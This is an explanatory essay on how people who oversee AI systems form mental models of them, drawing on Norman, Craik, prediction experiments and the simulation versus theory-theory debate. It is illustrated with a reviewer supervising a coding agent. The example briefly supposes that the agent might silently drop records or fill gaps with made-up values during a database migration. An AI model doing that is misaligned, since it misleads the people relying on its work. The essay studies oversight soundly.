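# How human overseers form mental models of AI systems and where those models fail

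## What an overseer's mental model has to predict

An overseer is anyone who decides whether to rely on, approve, correct or stop an AI system's work. That decision depends heavily on how well the overseer can predict what the system will do. Overseers work from a mental model of the system, their beliefs about what it can do, what information it has and how it tends to behave.

Suppose a reviewer at a software company supervises a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands by itself. She asks it to rename one setting everywhere in a program. The agent changes it in eleven places but misses a twelfth, a mistake even a trainee should avoid. The next job is to move the customer database to a new format, which takes an experienced engineer most of a day. She has to decide whether to let the agent try and how closely to watch it.

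Few reviewers would hand the database to a trainee who had missed the twelfth place. The same inference is less reliable for an AI system. *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* (Saßmannshausen and Wagener, 2026) describes current systems as having "jagged intelligence", superhuman on some tasks and brittle on others, and argues that mental models from older machines and from human teamwork fit such systems badly. The reviewer can still learn from the failure, but she has to work out its cause. The agent may be poor at this sort of search, it may have lacked permission to open the folder containing the twelfth place, or it may have been following an instruction file that excluded that folder. Each possibility leads to a different forecast of how the agent would handle the database.

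Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when necessary, with the aim of reducing the risks of using it for a specific task. They say a person can intervene only with enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to do so. That understanding comes from the person's mental model. Their definition concerns people whom an organisation has assigned to the role, as the law sometimes requires, but an ordinary user deciding whether to paste an AI's answer into a report has the same problem on a smaller scale and also counts as an overseer.

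### Where the term comes from

Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, proposed that thought predicts events by imitating them. A person translates an outside process into symbols, works from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into an expectation about the world. An engineer can therefore conclude that a bridge will bear a train without building test bridges. Craik compared this "small-scale model" in the head to Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations as tides do. He also recognized that a working model is an analogy and must break down somewhere, because it differs from the thing it imitates.

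Philip Johnson-Laird developed the idea into a theory of reasoning in his 1983 book *Mental Models*. *Reasoning about possibilities* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024) says that Craik had still supposed that reasoning runs on verbal rules. In Johnson-Laird's theory, people build models of the situation that some sentences describe and accept a conclusion if it holds in all of them. The theory also predicts particular mistakes. Suppose that either Jane is kneeling by the fire and watching television, or Mark is standing at the window and looking into the garden. Jane is in fact kneeling by the fire. Most people conclude that she is watching television, but this does not follow, because the statement about Mark could be the true one, and then Jane may be kneeling there with the television off. Johnson-Laird and Ragni argue that people make this error with great confidence because their quick models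 represent what is true in each possibility and omit what is false.

The term came to be applied to everyday machines largely through Donald Norman's work. His chapter *Some Observations on Mental Models*, also published in 1983, distinguishes the machine, a designer's or teacher's accurate description of it, the user's mental model, and the researcher's account of that mental model. Norman watched people do sums on pocket calculators and found that their models were incomplete and unstable, and that they mixed up one calculator's features with another's. They pressed the clear button several times, even on machines that did not need clearing. The habit had some use, because one rule that worked on every calculator spared them from remembering what each machine needed. For Norman, a mental model need not be technically accurate, but it must be functional, which requires predictive power.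 The user must be able to "run" it mentally and see what would happen.

*Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, an early report from the US National Academies, describes a mental model as knowledge that lets a user try out actions in the head before choosing one. Habit alone does not allow this. Someone who copies a printing command from a note stuck to the screen can print a file but cannot work out what a different command would do.

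AI researchers now use the term "mental model" more loosely. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies and found that some treat a mental model as an understanding of how the system behaves, some as an understanding of how it works inside, and others as an analogy or a set of human traits that people attach to it. They add that researchers often use the term interchangeably with "folk theories", and that interviews, drawing exercises and prediction tests each rest on different assumptions about what a mental model is. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) uses the term for people's views of whether an AI is autonomous or sentient. Those views may change how people treat the AI without helping them predict its next error.

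The term "theory of mind" is more confusing, because it can refer to a machine's understanding of people or, as in an overseer's case, a person's understanding of a machine. Van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025), in *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, use it in the first sense, for an ability that engineers might build into a machine. Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues (2025), in *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI*, criticise tests that score language models on this ability and would rather study how people and AI systems adapt to each other.

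In oversight, "mental model" is most useful in its narrow sense, a simplified picture of a system that a person uses to predict and explain what it does. One way to form such a picture is mindreading, also called theory of mind, which means representing and reasoning about another's mental states. People may do this by simulating the other mind or by applying a theory of how minds work, and they can do it whether or not the system has a mind. An overseer can also forecast from a system's track record without attributing any beliefs or aims to it.

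### Four things to predict

The reviewer first wants to know whether the agent will succeed. This is a question about ability, but an average success rate is a poor guide to a particular job. If the agent completes nine jobs in ten, she still does not know whether the database job will be one it fails.

An overseer also has to predict what the agent has perceived or been told. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a user who wrongly believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore, and so may unintentionally send sensitive data to an outside company. Programmers use .gitignore to list files that version-control software should leave out of the shared record, often because they contain passwords. The opposite mistake is to assume that the agent knows something it has never seen or been told, such as a decision from yesterday's meeting.

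The reviewer also has to predict what the agent will choose to do. Suppose the agent finds, halfway through the job, that some customer records do not fit the new format. It could stop and ask, drop the records, or fill the gaps with made-up values. It is able to do any of these, so the reviewer could judge its ability perfectly and still not know which to expect.

Finally, she needs to know why the agent did what it did, because the reason determines what she can infer from the episode. If the agent missed the twelfth place because its search tool returns only the first eleven results, the same fault could ruin its work on a large database. If it missed the place because an instruction put the folder off limits, the miss isn't evidence of poor ability.

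*From Use to Oversight* (2026) summarises earlier research that divided mental models differently. That research concluded that people who played a collaborative game with an AI agent modelled its overall behaviour, its knowledge of various topics, and its individual outputs. This may be enough for a game, but a person who might have to stop an agent also needs to think about its choices and reasons.

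A person who is good at one of these predictions may not be good at the others. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) note in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* that people can often predict what an algorithm will do while knowing little about how it works, but that detecting its errors often requires some understanding of its internals. For example, anyone who knows arithmetic can predict a pocket calculator's right answers, but predicting a wrong one requires knowing how the calculator rounds.

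### What kind of system this is

Most current AI agents are built on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, which developers set by training rather than by hand. In the first stage of training, the program receives passages of text, most of them written by people, and predicts the next word or piece of a word. After each attempt, the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. After enough of these adjustments, the program can continue almost any document much as a person would. Yin and colleagues point out that the training text includes a vast amount of human talk about beliefs, desires and intentions. A language model can therefore talk fluently about motives whatever is going on inside it.

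Developers then train the model further in two ways. They reward answers that fit a helpful character, as rated by people or other models, until the model responds as a courteous assistant in most conversations. They also reward it for solving mathematical and programming problems whose results a computer can check. This training strengthens whatever led to a correct result, whether or not the model's steps resemble a person's.

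A language model becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it, and the output is added to the text the model continues. This loop may repeat hundreds of times in one job. At each turn, the model can use only what it learned in training and the text currently in its input, called the context. If the twelfth file never entered the context, the agent could only have guessed its contents.

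This combination of training makes an AI system hard to predict. An overseer has some reason to expect human patterns, because the system was trained on human text, and some reason to expect a pleasant assistant, because of its character training. Its training on tasks is a reason to be careful with both expectations.

### How good is a mental model?

The most direct test of a mental model is to ask people what a system will do with new inputs and count how often they are right. Popowski and colleagues did this with 1,250 participants and 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts. Each participant studied a feed that one algorithm had ranked, practised with feedback, and then predicted which of two unseen posts the algorithm would place higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants averaged 85% when the algorithm followed a single, familiar concept and applied it much as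 they would, and 54% when it didn't meet all of these conditions. Technical complexity mattered little. Participants could predict the rankings of a large language model that rated how factual a post sounded, but stayed within ten percentage points of guessing when the algorithm counted first-person pronouns such as "I" and "we".

The same experiment shows that people can score well on this test with a wrong model. One participant scored 87% by putting the post with fewer words on top, although the algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. Word count happened to correlate with that ratio in these posts. About 8% of participants scored 80% or more with a model that had little or no resemblance to the real rule. Such a model predicts well until the correlation breaks, and an overseer can't tell from its accuracy on similar cases when that will happen.

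Other studies measure people's confidence in a model's answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed participants a language model's answers with its explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants tended to overestimate the model's accuracy, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old, so the size of the error may have changed, but the method is still useful.

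An overseer's confidence in a system's answers can be judged on calibration and discrimination, which are easy to confuse. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the frequency of right answers. For example, about 70% of the answers that an overseer gives 70% confidence should be right. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. If a system is right 70% of the time, an overseer who gives every answer 70% confidence has perfect calibration but no discrimination. A common score for discrimination, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

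*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a scenario in which a language model's confidence signal was well calibrated, but using it to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding more than half of the valid answers.

A third approach is to judge the decisions that people make with their mental models. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) gave 45 people machine translations of spoken French. For each sentence, participants could accept the machine's version or request a professional one. A separate program then answered a question about the passage. A correct answer earned up to 12 points, minus a deduction for each professional translation, so replacing one sentence in four left nine points and replacing all of them left none. Participants lost six points if they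 missed an error that made the program answer wrongly. The researchers computed regret as the best possible score minus the actual one.

With practice, regret fell among participants with intermediate or fluent French but rose among those with only basic French, because they began replacing more sentences to be safe. Highlighting likely errors improved the answers but encouraged over-reliance, and participants learned less about the system. Some groups had only four to seven members, so the differences between them are imprecise. The design still has an advantage over asking for opinions, because it penalizes both misplaced reliance and needless caution.

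A person can trust an AI system a lot but predict it poorly, or the reverse, although Popowski and colleagues observe that people trust algorithms more when they can predict them. Imagine an agent that attempts 20 tasks and fails at four. Checking a task costs $1 and always catches a failure, while an uncaught failure costs $10. Ana trusts the agent and expects every task to succeed. Ben is wary of it and expects six tasks to fail, including the four that do. Carla distrusts it entirely and expects every task to fail. Each of them checks only the tasks they expect to fail.

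| Overseer | Tasks checked | Correct predictions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 16 of 20 | 40 |
| Ben | 6 | 18 of 20 | 6 |
| Carla | 20 | 4 of 20 | 20 |

Ana has the most trust and the highest total loss. Carla predicts far worse than Ana, but her total is half of Ana's because undetected failures add so much loss here. Carla's policy would be right for someone who knew that one task in five fails but not which ones, because skipping a check carries an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, twice the loss from checking. Ben's total is 14 lower than Carla's, entirely because he knows roughly where the failures lie.

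## Simulation and theory as two ways of understanding minds

Suppose the reviewer gives the database job to a human contractor, Daniel, instead of the AI agent. Halfway through, he faces the same choice as the agent about records that do not fit the new format. He can ask the client, drop the records or make up values. The reviewer knows that Daniel wants to hand over a complete database on Friday and that he believes the client can supply the missing details within an hour, so she predicts that he will ask.

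Philosophers and psychologists have argued since the 1980s about how people use such knowledge to make such predictions. According to theory-theory, the reviewer applies principles about how minds work. According to simulation theory, she uses her own mind as a model of Daniel's. The two methods work under different conditions, so they may fail differently when an AI agent takes Daniel's place.

### The two accounts

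Theory-theorists hold that people have a largely tacit body of principles about how mental states lead to one another and to action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of the "law of the practical syllogism". If a person wants an outcome and believes an action will bring it about, then, other things being equal, the person will decide to take that action. The reviewer combines this principle with what she knows Daniel wants and believes, and infers that he will decide to ask. Other principles help her work out what he believes. Under a "law of sight", a person with working eyes who looks at an object in good conditions will see it, so if the error message was on the screen in front of Daniel, she can infer that he knows about the records.

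The reviewer could not write these principles down. Most theory-theorists compare them to the rules of grammar, which speakers follow without being able to state, as Robins explains in *Mindreading and Tacit Knowledge*. Some think children work the principles out much as scientists do, by forming and revising hypotheses, while others think much of the theory is innate. In *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, Stich and Nichols (1995) count any stored body of information about psychological processes as a theory, even if some of it is false or it consists of rules of thumb, such as "People in a hurry skip checks", rather than anything like scientific laws.

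Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed simulation theory in its modern form in 1986, and Alvin Goldman became one of its most influential defenders. In their view, the reviewer can use her own ability to make decisions, so she does not need a principle about how people decide. She imagines wanting what Daniel wants and believing what he believes. Her ordinary decision-making process works on these pretend states as it would on real ones and produces a decision to write to the client. This decision is also pretend, so instead of sending a message, she attributes the decision to Daniel and predicts that he will write. Stich and Nichols (1992) describe this in *Folk Psychology* as running the decision-making system "off-line", disconnected from action.

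Simulation theorists disagree about the last step. Goldman thinks the reviewer uses introspection to identify the kind of state her simulation has produced, then judges that Daniel is in that kind of state. Gordon thinks she doesn't need introspection. To find out whether Daniel believes the client can help, she imagines being Daniel and asks herself whether the client can help.

Stich and Nichols illustrate the contrast between the two theories with an aeroplane. An engineer who wants to know how a new plane will behave at a certain speed can calculate the answer from its specifications and a textbook on aerodynamics, or build a model and watch it in a wind tunnel. The second method also needs a little theory, to decide which features of the plane to copy, but most of the answer comes from watching the model. An engineer who only imagines the wind tunnel has no model to watch and must rely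 on what they already know about planes. Someone who imagines another person making a decision is in a better position, because they can use their own decision-making system as the model.

Simulation theorists have argued that their account is simpler because the reviewer already has a decision-making process, so it seems wasteful for her to store a description of one as well. Stich and Nichols reply that simulation requires an additional mechanism to supply pretend beliefs and desires and prevent the person from acting on the result.

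The word "simulation" also covers the much less controversial practice of literally putting oneself in another person's situation, which *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation* (Stich and Nichols, 1997) separates from the use of pretend inputs. One can predict what someone will see through a peephole by looking through it, or predict a colleague's sum of 123, 456 and 789 by adding the numbers. An overseer of an AI agent can likewise read the instruction file that the agent received and notice whether anything in it is unclear. Nobody doubts that people sometimes do this, but there is a dispute over whether people can run their own minds on beliefs and desires that they do not have.

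### Quarantine and egocentric error

Quarantine means keeping one's own beliefs and preferences out of a simulation of someone else. Suppose the reviewer knows that the client left for a holiday this morning and cannot be reached, but Daniel does not. If she lets that fact into her simulation, she will wrongly predict that he won't write. If she hates bothering clients and Daniel doesn't, she has to set that dislike aside too.

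According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, simulation theorists think that people start by attributing their own current states to others and adjust only when they notice a relevant difference. Adjusting takes effort because people's real beliefs and preferences keep influencing their judgment. Simulation theory therefore predicts egocentric errors, in which people attribute to others the states they would have themselves in the same situation.

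People sometimes wrongly assume that other minds are like their own. The curse of knowledge is the tendency to assume that others know what one knows, and the false consensus effect is the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's opinions and choices. Short and Riggs (2016), in *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*, describe a 1977 study in which Lee Ross and colleagues asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a large sign that read "REPENT". Students who agreed estimated that 60% of their fellow students would also agree, while those who refused estimated that 27% would agree. Short and Riggs regard this as excellent evidence for simulation, since the students thought others were more like themselves than they were.

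However, a theory could produce the same mistake. Stich and Nichols imagine Nichols predicting who Stich would think was president if Stich learned that Bill Clinton, then in office, had died. Nichols might have a tacit theory of how people update their beliefs, but to apply it he would also need to know who Stich thinks is vice president. If they have never discussed this, the obvious course is for Nichols to assume that Stich shares his own belief. Someone who fills gaps in a theory this way will show the curse of knowledge whenever the assumption is wrong.

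Short and Riggs object that such a theory would be very complicated to implement, because some of the predictor's own beliefs will contradict what the predictor knows about the target. They take this point from a later book by Nichols and Stich. But a simulator has to remove the same contradictions as part of quarantine. Egocentric errors fit naturally with simulation, but they don't rule out a theory.

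### The bridge objection and the similarity condition

In 1987, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that simulation is a form of theorizing. If he imagines being a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, his answer depends on his knowledge of physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that someone who wrongly thinks no bridge can bear more than its own weight will imagine a two-ton bridge collapsing under a three-ton elephant. Pretending to be the bridge adds nothing to what the person already believes about bridges. Dennett saw no reason why pretending to have another person's beliefs should be any different.

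Heal and Goldman replied that people differ greatly from bridges but resemble one another. Robins reports two requirements that Goldman set out in 1989, which together form the similarity condition. The process that drives the simulation must be the same as the one that drives the target, or similar in the relevant respects, and it must start from the same or relevantly similar states. When both requirements hold, the simulator can reach the right answer without knowing how either process works. The reviewer can simulate Daniel without a theory of decision-making because her decision-making works much as his does. A bridge has no such process, so she can only imagine its behaviour by drawing on what she knows about bridges.

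The philosopher Frank Jackson objected in 1999 that this reply still relies on theory. To use her own mind as a model of Daniel's, the reviewer has to assume that he resembles her, and she presumably infers this from a general principle such as "human beings are psychologically similar". One response is that simulation may work because people are alike, whether or not the simulator believes they are. Salt likewise dissolves in water because of its molecular structure, and it needs no knowledge of chemistry to do so.

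Many simulation theorists have conceded that a simulator relies on a background assumption, which Martin Davies and Tony Stone call the "Me-You Principle". Roughly, if I would have certain thoughts in certain circumstances, then other things being equal, so would the other person. The concession is limited, because the simulator still has to run the simulation to learn what those thoughts would be. Similarly, an engineer who trusts a wind tunnel has to believe that the model resembles the plane, but still has to test the model to learn how the plane will fly.

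Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, raised a deeper difficulty for simulation theory, which she defends. Suppose a man could disconnect his heart, feed it the pretend input of three flights of stairs, and use its response to predict someone else's heart rate. His heart's size, layout and muscle strength would each affect many related predictions, just as each statement in a theory of hearts would. On one leading definition, a person tacitly knows a theory if something inside them has a causal structure that matches the theory's logical structure. The man would therefore have a tacit theory of hearts simply because he has a heart he can consult, and a mind running off-line would count as a tacit theory of minds for the same reason. Robins accepts this conclusion and argues that simulation theory collapses into theory-theory. Heal instead took it as a reason to stop treating the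 dispute as one about hidden mechanisms. She argued that thinking about someone's thought normally requires thinking about its subject matter, so predicting a colleague's views on bank rates draws on one's own ability to think about bank rates.

Heal identified a difference between simulation and theory that matters in practice, whatever label we use. Someone who uses one heart as a model of others seems guaranteed to get true answers as long as the hearts are similar, and cannot forget part of the model. A theory can be false even of the things it was meant to describe, but the person who holds it can correct it when evidence comes in. Learning that a model differs from its target does not change the model, so the person using it has to correct for the difference every time.

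Heal also proposed that people can simulate only processes that lead from one state with content, such as a belief that something is so, to another in a way that makes rational sense. If you want sushi and believe you can order it by calling a restaurant, I can predict your call by imagining the same want and belief. If you have taken a drug, imagining that I have taken it does not help me predict how it will affect your mood. The drug works by chemistry, not by giving you a reason, so I need information about what such drugs do. Heal thus accepted a role for theory but gave simulation the central task of predicting how people reason and decide.

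### When the target is an AI system

Theory-theory doesn't restrict what a theory can be about. The reviewer could learn principles about language models, such as that a model has no information about events after its training unless someone puts it into the model's context. Her predictions would then be as good as those principles. But the theory she uses most fluently is about people. Its principles include that people who see a message know about it and that people who want a result take the steps they believe will produce it. She may apply these principles to the agent because they are the ones she has, and since they are tacit, she may not notice.

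Goldman's two requirements are harder for an AI agent to meet than for Daniel. The agent's training does not generally guarantee that it chooses its next command by a process like human decision-making, even where its output reads like a person's. The agent and the reviewer also have different starting states, because the agent works from its training and its context, while the reviewer remembers the client, last month's failed migration and what her manager said yesterday. She can reduce this second difference by reading the context, but that does not make her decision process more like the agent's.

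Simulation may still predict a system that works differently from the overseer if both reach the correct answer. For example, a person can predict a pocket calculator's correct answers by doing the sum. Likewise, a reviewer who works out the correct way to convert a date format will often predict what a capable agent does. Simulation fails when the system makes a mistake the reviewer would not make. Overseers most need to predict mistakes, so success on ordinary cases is weak evidence that simulation will be useful to them.

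Heal's restriction suggests when a reviewer can simulate an agent and when the reviewer needs theory. Suppose the agent reads that a test failed because a file is missing and then searches for the file. The search makes sense given what the agent read, so the reviewer can anticipate it by thinking about what a missing file calls for. A search tool that returns only the first eleven results is more like the drug. It changes what the agent does without giving it a reason, so the reviewer has to know about the tool and can't discover its effect by imagining the agent's position. The same holds for a limit on context length, or for a habit left by training that serves no purpose in the present job.

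If people can simulate a target without believing that it resembles them, as the salt reply to Jackson holds, they can also simulate one that does not resemble them and fail to notice the problem. Gordon accepts that people can imagine themselves in the place of almost anything, even a suspension bridge. The similarity condition specifies when a simulation will be reliable but not when people will attempt one, so experiments are needed to determine whether people simulate machines.

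### The argument from error

If simulation and theory fail in different circumstances, people's mistakes may reveal which of them they use. Stich and Nichols first used this idea to argue against simulation theory. Someone who relies on a theory will mispredict behavior that depends on a quirk of human psychology the theory leaves out. Someone who simulates has the quirk too, so it should affect their simulated decision just as it affects a real one, even if they don't know about it.

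People often fail to predict such quirks. In an experiment by Ross and colleagues, participants took a test that seemed to show they were unusually good or bad at telling real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers later explained that the results were bogus, but participants went on believing them. When Stich and Nichols described the experiment to their students and asked what the participants would say, the students were wrong more often than right.

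An experiment with coffee mugs is harder to dismiss, because people had to predict their own behavior. Loewenstein and Adler let participants examine an engraved mug, then asked them to imagine owning it and name the lowest price at which they would sell it. Shortly afterwards, the researchers gave them such a mug and offered to buy it back. Stich and Nichols report that participants systematically asked for more than they had predicted. The predictions failed even though simulator and target were the same person, which meets the similarity condition about as well as possible.

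Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, developed the argument by looking at the direction of people's errors. When asked to draw the path of a rubber ring through the air after it leaves a spiral waterslide, many people wrongly continue the curve, as if the ring had stored up a tendency to turn. Almost nobody draws it curving the other way. People who tested a scale model of the slide might measure badly, but their errors would scatter evenly around the true path. Errors that all lean one way suggest a false theory of motion. Saxe argues that people's errors about minds also lean in particular directions, which match their beliefs about how minds work.

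One such error is to expect too much rationality. People think that they and others follow logic and probability theory more closely than they do. Saxe suggests that this is why some famous experiments in social psychology still surprise people. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 study of obedience, an experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which the participants did not know were fake. Short and Riggs report that Milgram described the set-up to 14 psychology students at Yale, who predicted that between 0 and 3 people in 100 would continue to the strongest shock, and that 26 of the 40 participants did so.

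People also make the opposite error and expect too much self-serving bias. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives separately how often each was responsible for good and bad events in the marriage, and how their partner would answer. Each expected the partner to claim extra credit for the good events and avoid blame for the bad ones. Saxe reports that people actually took as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good. Students who did not know the couples expected even more self-serving answers. Kruger and Gilovich called this expectation of bias "naive cynicism".

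Simulation theorists commonly defend their view by arguing that the simulation ran properly but had the wrong inputs, meaning the wrong beliefs or desires. Saxe accepts this as an explanation of the curse of knowledge, since a simulator who forgets to remove a piece of private knowledge will attribute it to everyone. She denies that it explains the other errors. A defender would have to say why the inputs go wrong in a way that makes people overrate others' reasoning in general but judge it too harshly where others have a familiar motive to flatter themselves.

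Saxe's clearest example is an experiment by Ted Ruffman, in which a four-year-old and an adult sit before a round dish of red and green beads and a square dish of yellow ones. A bead from the round dish goes into a bag under cover, and only the child knows that it is green. When asked what colour the adult thinks it is, children overwhelmingly answer red. A child who simulated the adult well would say that the adult doesn't know, while one who let their own knowledge into the simulation would say green. Saxe argues that "red" makes sense only if the child is applying the false rule that anyone ignorant of something must be wrong about it.

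### Replies on behalf of simulation

Paul Harris, a psychologist who defended simulation theory, gave a specific version of the wrong-inputs reply. He argued that participants in the suicide-note study believed their results for about an hour before learning the truth, while Stich and Nichols's students heard the whole story at once and so could not easily imagine the participants' earlier confidence. Stich and Nichols welcomed this as a testable claim and told the story in two separate stages to a handful of students, most of whom still got it wrong. They also cited Günter Bierbrauer's re-enactment of Milgram's experiment, in which observers watched one person obey to the end and still greatly underestimated how many others would. Observers who acted the participant's part themselves made the same mistake.

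Stich and Nichols object more broadly that pretend inputs always differ from real ones in some respect, so a determined defender can explain away any failure. Simulation theorists therefore have to specify in advance which differences matter. Short and Riggs come closer to doing this by proposing that people often fail to simulate a bias when the situation that triggers it has an emotional force they do not feel. Milgram's students were calm and had time to reflect, while his participants faced an insistent authority and many showed signs of extreme tension. Short and Riggs add that a mismatch can arise without emotion if the target decides quickly and intuitively while the predictor reasons slowly.

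The suicide-note study offers some support for this proposal. Ross and colleagues had other people watch the sessions live through a one-way mirror, and these observers kept believing in the participants' supposed ability even after learning that the results were bogus. Watching the sessions seems to have given them the bias that students who heard about the study in a classroom could not foresee. Bierbrauer's result is harder to reconcile with the proposal, although acting a part may not create the pressure that Milgram's participants felt.

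Short and Riggs have more trouble explaining the married couples. They point out that the original findings were more complicated than Saxe's summary, because spouses claimed too much responsibility for bad events as well as good ones, probably because people remember their own actions more easily than their partner's. On their account, the predictors failed to simulate this effect of memory. That would explain why predictors did not expect people to take too much blame, but not why they expected people to dodge it. When the researchers asked the student observers for their reasons, 83% described a theory of self-interested bias for at least one of the activities. Short and Riggs rightly warn that a person can describe a prediction in theoretical terms without having used a theory to make it, but the theory these students described matches the direction of their error, and this remains the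 best of Saxe's adult cases.

Short and Riggs suggest that the child's error with the beads is a slip in processing, which would explain it without a false rule about ignorance. To model the adult, the child has to suppress the fact that the bead is green. If the child is still suppressing it when answering, "green" is unavailable and only "red" remains.

Heal answered the argument from error with her restriction to rational processes. She argued that owning a mug does not make it a better mug, so the higher selling price has no rational explanation and we should not expect simulation to predict it. Stich and Nichols think she stretches "rational" to fit the results. They compare the mug with a story about two travellers who reach the airport half an hour late. One learns that his flight left on time, the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Nearly everyone predicts that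 the second man will be more upset, yet both missed their flights and neither could have done anything about it. His reaction seems no more rational than the attachment to the mug, and the main difference is that people can predict his reaction but not the mug owners'.

Stich and Nichols suggest keeping the restriction but dropping the word "rational". Some mental mechanisms may respond to pretend beliefs and desires as they do to real ones, while others respond only to real ones, and research would have to determine which are which. This version of simulation theory can explain the mug case, because imagined ownership may not engage the mechanism that real ownership does. Stich and Nichols admit that it explains failed predictions just as well as theory-theory does. Neither theory predicts which errors people will make, though both can explain them afterwards. To test the theories, they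 recommend looking for people with damage to their own decision-making. It would count against simulation theory if such people still predicted others' decisions normally, and against theory-theory if the two abilities failed together.

Nichols and Stich retreated further in their 2003 book. They observed that people often mispredict perceptual illusions and biased decisions but are better at predicting, for example, what conclusions someone will draw from evidence. They concluded that accurate mindreading probably relies on simulation and inaccurate mindreading does not. Saxe rejects this division, arguing that a rough theory survives because its shortcuts usually work, so it will produce mostly correct predictions and some systematic errors. Accurate predictions therefore don't establish that people are simulating, much as errors don't rule out simulation under the restricted simulation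 theory.

### Hybrid views

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most researchers now think that people both simulate and theorise to understand minds, but the evidence does not yet establish what each contributes. Some hybrid accounts, including Nichols and Stich's, hold that people rely mainly on a tacit theory and supplement it with simulation. Others, including Heal's and Goldman's, give simulation the larger role.

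A single prediction can use both theory and simulation, with simulation helping to judge whether a rule from the theory applies. Suppose I know that Jimmy is happy whenever he finds a dollar, and that he has just found one. I can infer that he is happy without simulating anything. But the rule has exceptions that nobody could list in full, and I may recognise them by imagining myself in his place. For example, if his sister lost the dollar and is crying over it, I will hesitate to apply the rule.

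Theory can also steer a simulation. Stich and Nichols, building on Heal, describe three points at which a predictor's beliefs may do this. If the reviewer believes that contractors care only about deadlines, she may give "Daniel" the wrong desires before the simulation starts. While it runs, annoyance with contractors may affect her reasoning. After it ends, she may discard a good result because a colleague has assured her that Daniel always cuts corners. Saxe likewise accepts that a hybrid can explain the errors she describes, provided that the person's theory of minds helps to set up and limit the simulation, though the hybrid loses the simplicity that made simulation attractive.

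Clinical evidence also supports simulation theory for at least one emotion. People with Huntington's disease, which damages a brain mechanism for disgust, have difficulty both feeling disgust and recognising it in other people's faces, although their general perception and their knowledge about disgust remain intact. But they can recognise disgust from visual signs other than the face, and the philosopher Luca Barlassina concludes that people use both simulation and theory. Few AI systems show an overseer a face, so this evidence is more relevant to the general dispute than to AI oversight.

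A hybrid account fits an overseer's situation well. She might use what she knows about the agent to decide which facts to imagine knowing, reason from those facts as she would for herself, and then correct the result for known peculiarities such as the search tool. If her prediction is wrong, the error could be in any of these steps.

### What errors about AI would reveal

An overseer can draw on at least three sources to predict an AI system. In self-projection, she assumes that the system knows, sees or decides as she does. In human projection, she relies on what is true of people in general, such as which tasks they find hard. She may also rely on a mistaken theory of how the system works, perhaps formed over years of using ordinary software. The table gives an error that each source could produce for each of the four things an overseer has to predict.

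| Prediction | Self-projection | Human projection | Mistaken theory of machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it do the task? | It will manage whatever I find easy | It will manage whatever most people find easy | It never slips when searching or copying |
| What does it know? | It knows what I know about the client | It remembers yesterday's meeting, as a colleague would | It keeps everything that anyone has typed into it |
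| What will it choose? | It will ask about odd records, because I would | It will ask, because a careful employee would | It will carry out the literal instruction and nothing else |
| Why did it fail? | It misread the sentence that confused me | It was careless or tired | Someone wrote a faulty line of code |

The columns often lead to the same prediction. The reviewer had probably expected the agent to find all twelve places in the program, so she was surprised when it missed the twelfth. She may have expected this because she would have found them all herself, because a trainee would have, or because the search function in ordinary software finds every match. Her surprise does not show which reason she had. Similarly, an overseer who assumes that the agent remembers yesterday's decision could be relying on her own memory, her experience of colleagues, or a belief that computers store everything.

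Less typical cases can help distinguish the sources of an overseer's predictions. For example, a reviewer may find a kind of puzzle easy but know that most people find it very hard. If she expects the agent to solve it easily, she may be projecting from herself, whereas if she expects it to struggle, she is more likely to be projecting from people in general. Researchers can also give some overseers a fact that the agent lacks and compare their predictions with those of overseers who never learned it. A difference between the two groups would indicate self-projection, because what most people know and how machines work are the same for both.

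Even this would not show that the first group had simulated the agent. Nichols could predict Stich's belief about the next president with a theory, using his own beliefs to fill gaps in it, and an overseer could do the same with an AI agent. Human projection is also ambiguous, since the overseer might apply a rule about what people find difficult or imagine a typical person attempting the task. To tell simulation from theory, researchers have to examine how people arrive at their predictions as well as which ones they get wrong.

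## What makes people treat a machine as a mind

The reviewer can forecast what the coding agent will do from its track record alone. But once she thinks "it didn't notice the folder" or "it was trying to save time", she has begun to treat the agent as a mind, and her forecast can fail in the same ways as simulations and theories of mind. This is called anthropomorphism, the attribution of human characteristics, especially mental ones, to something that is not human, and it takes very little to trigger.

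### Moving shapes and a typed conversation

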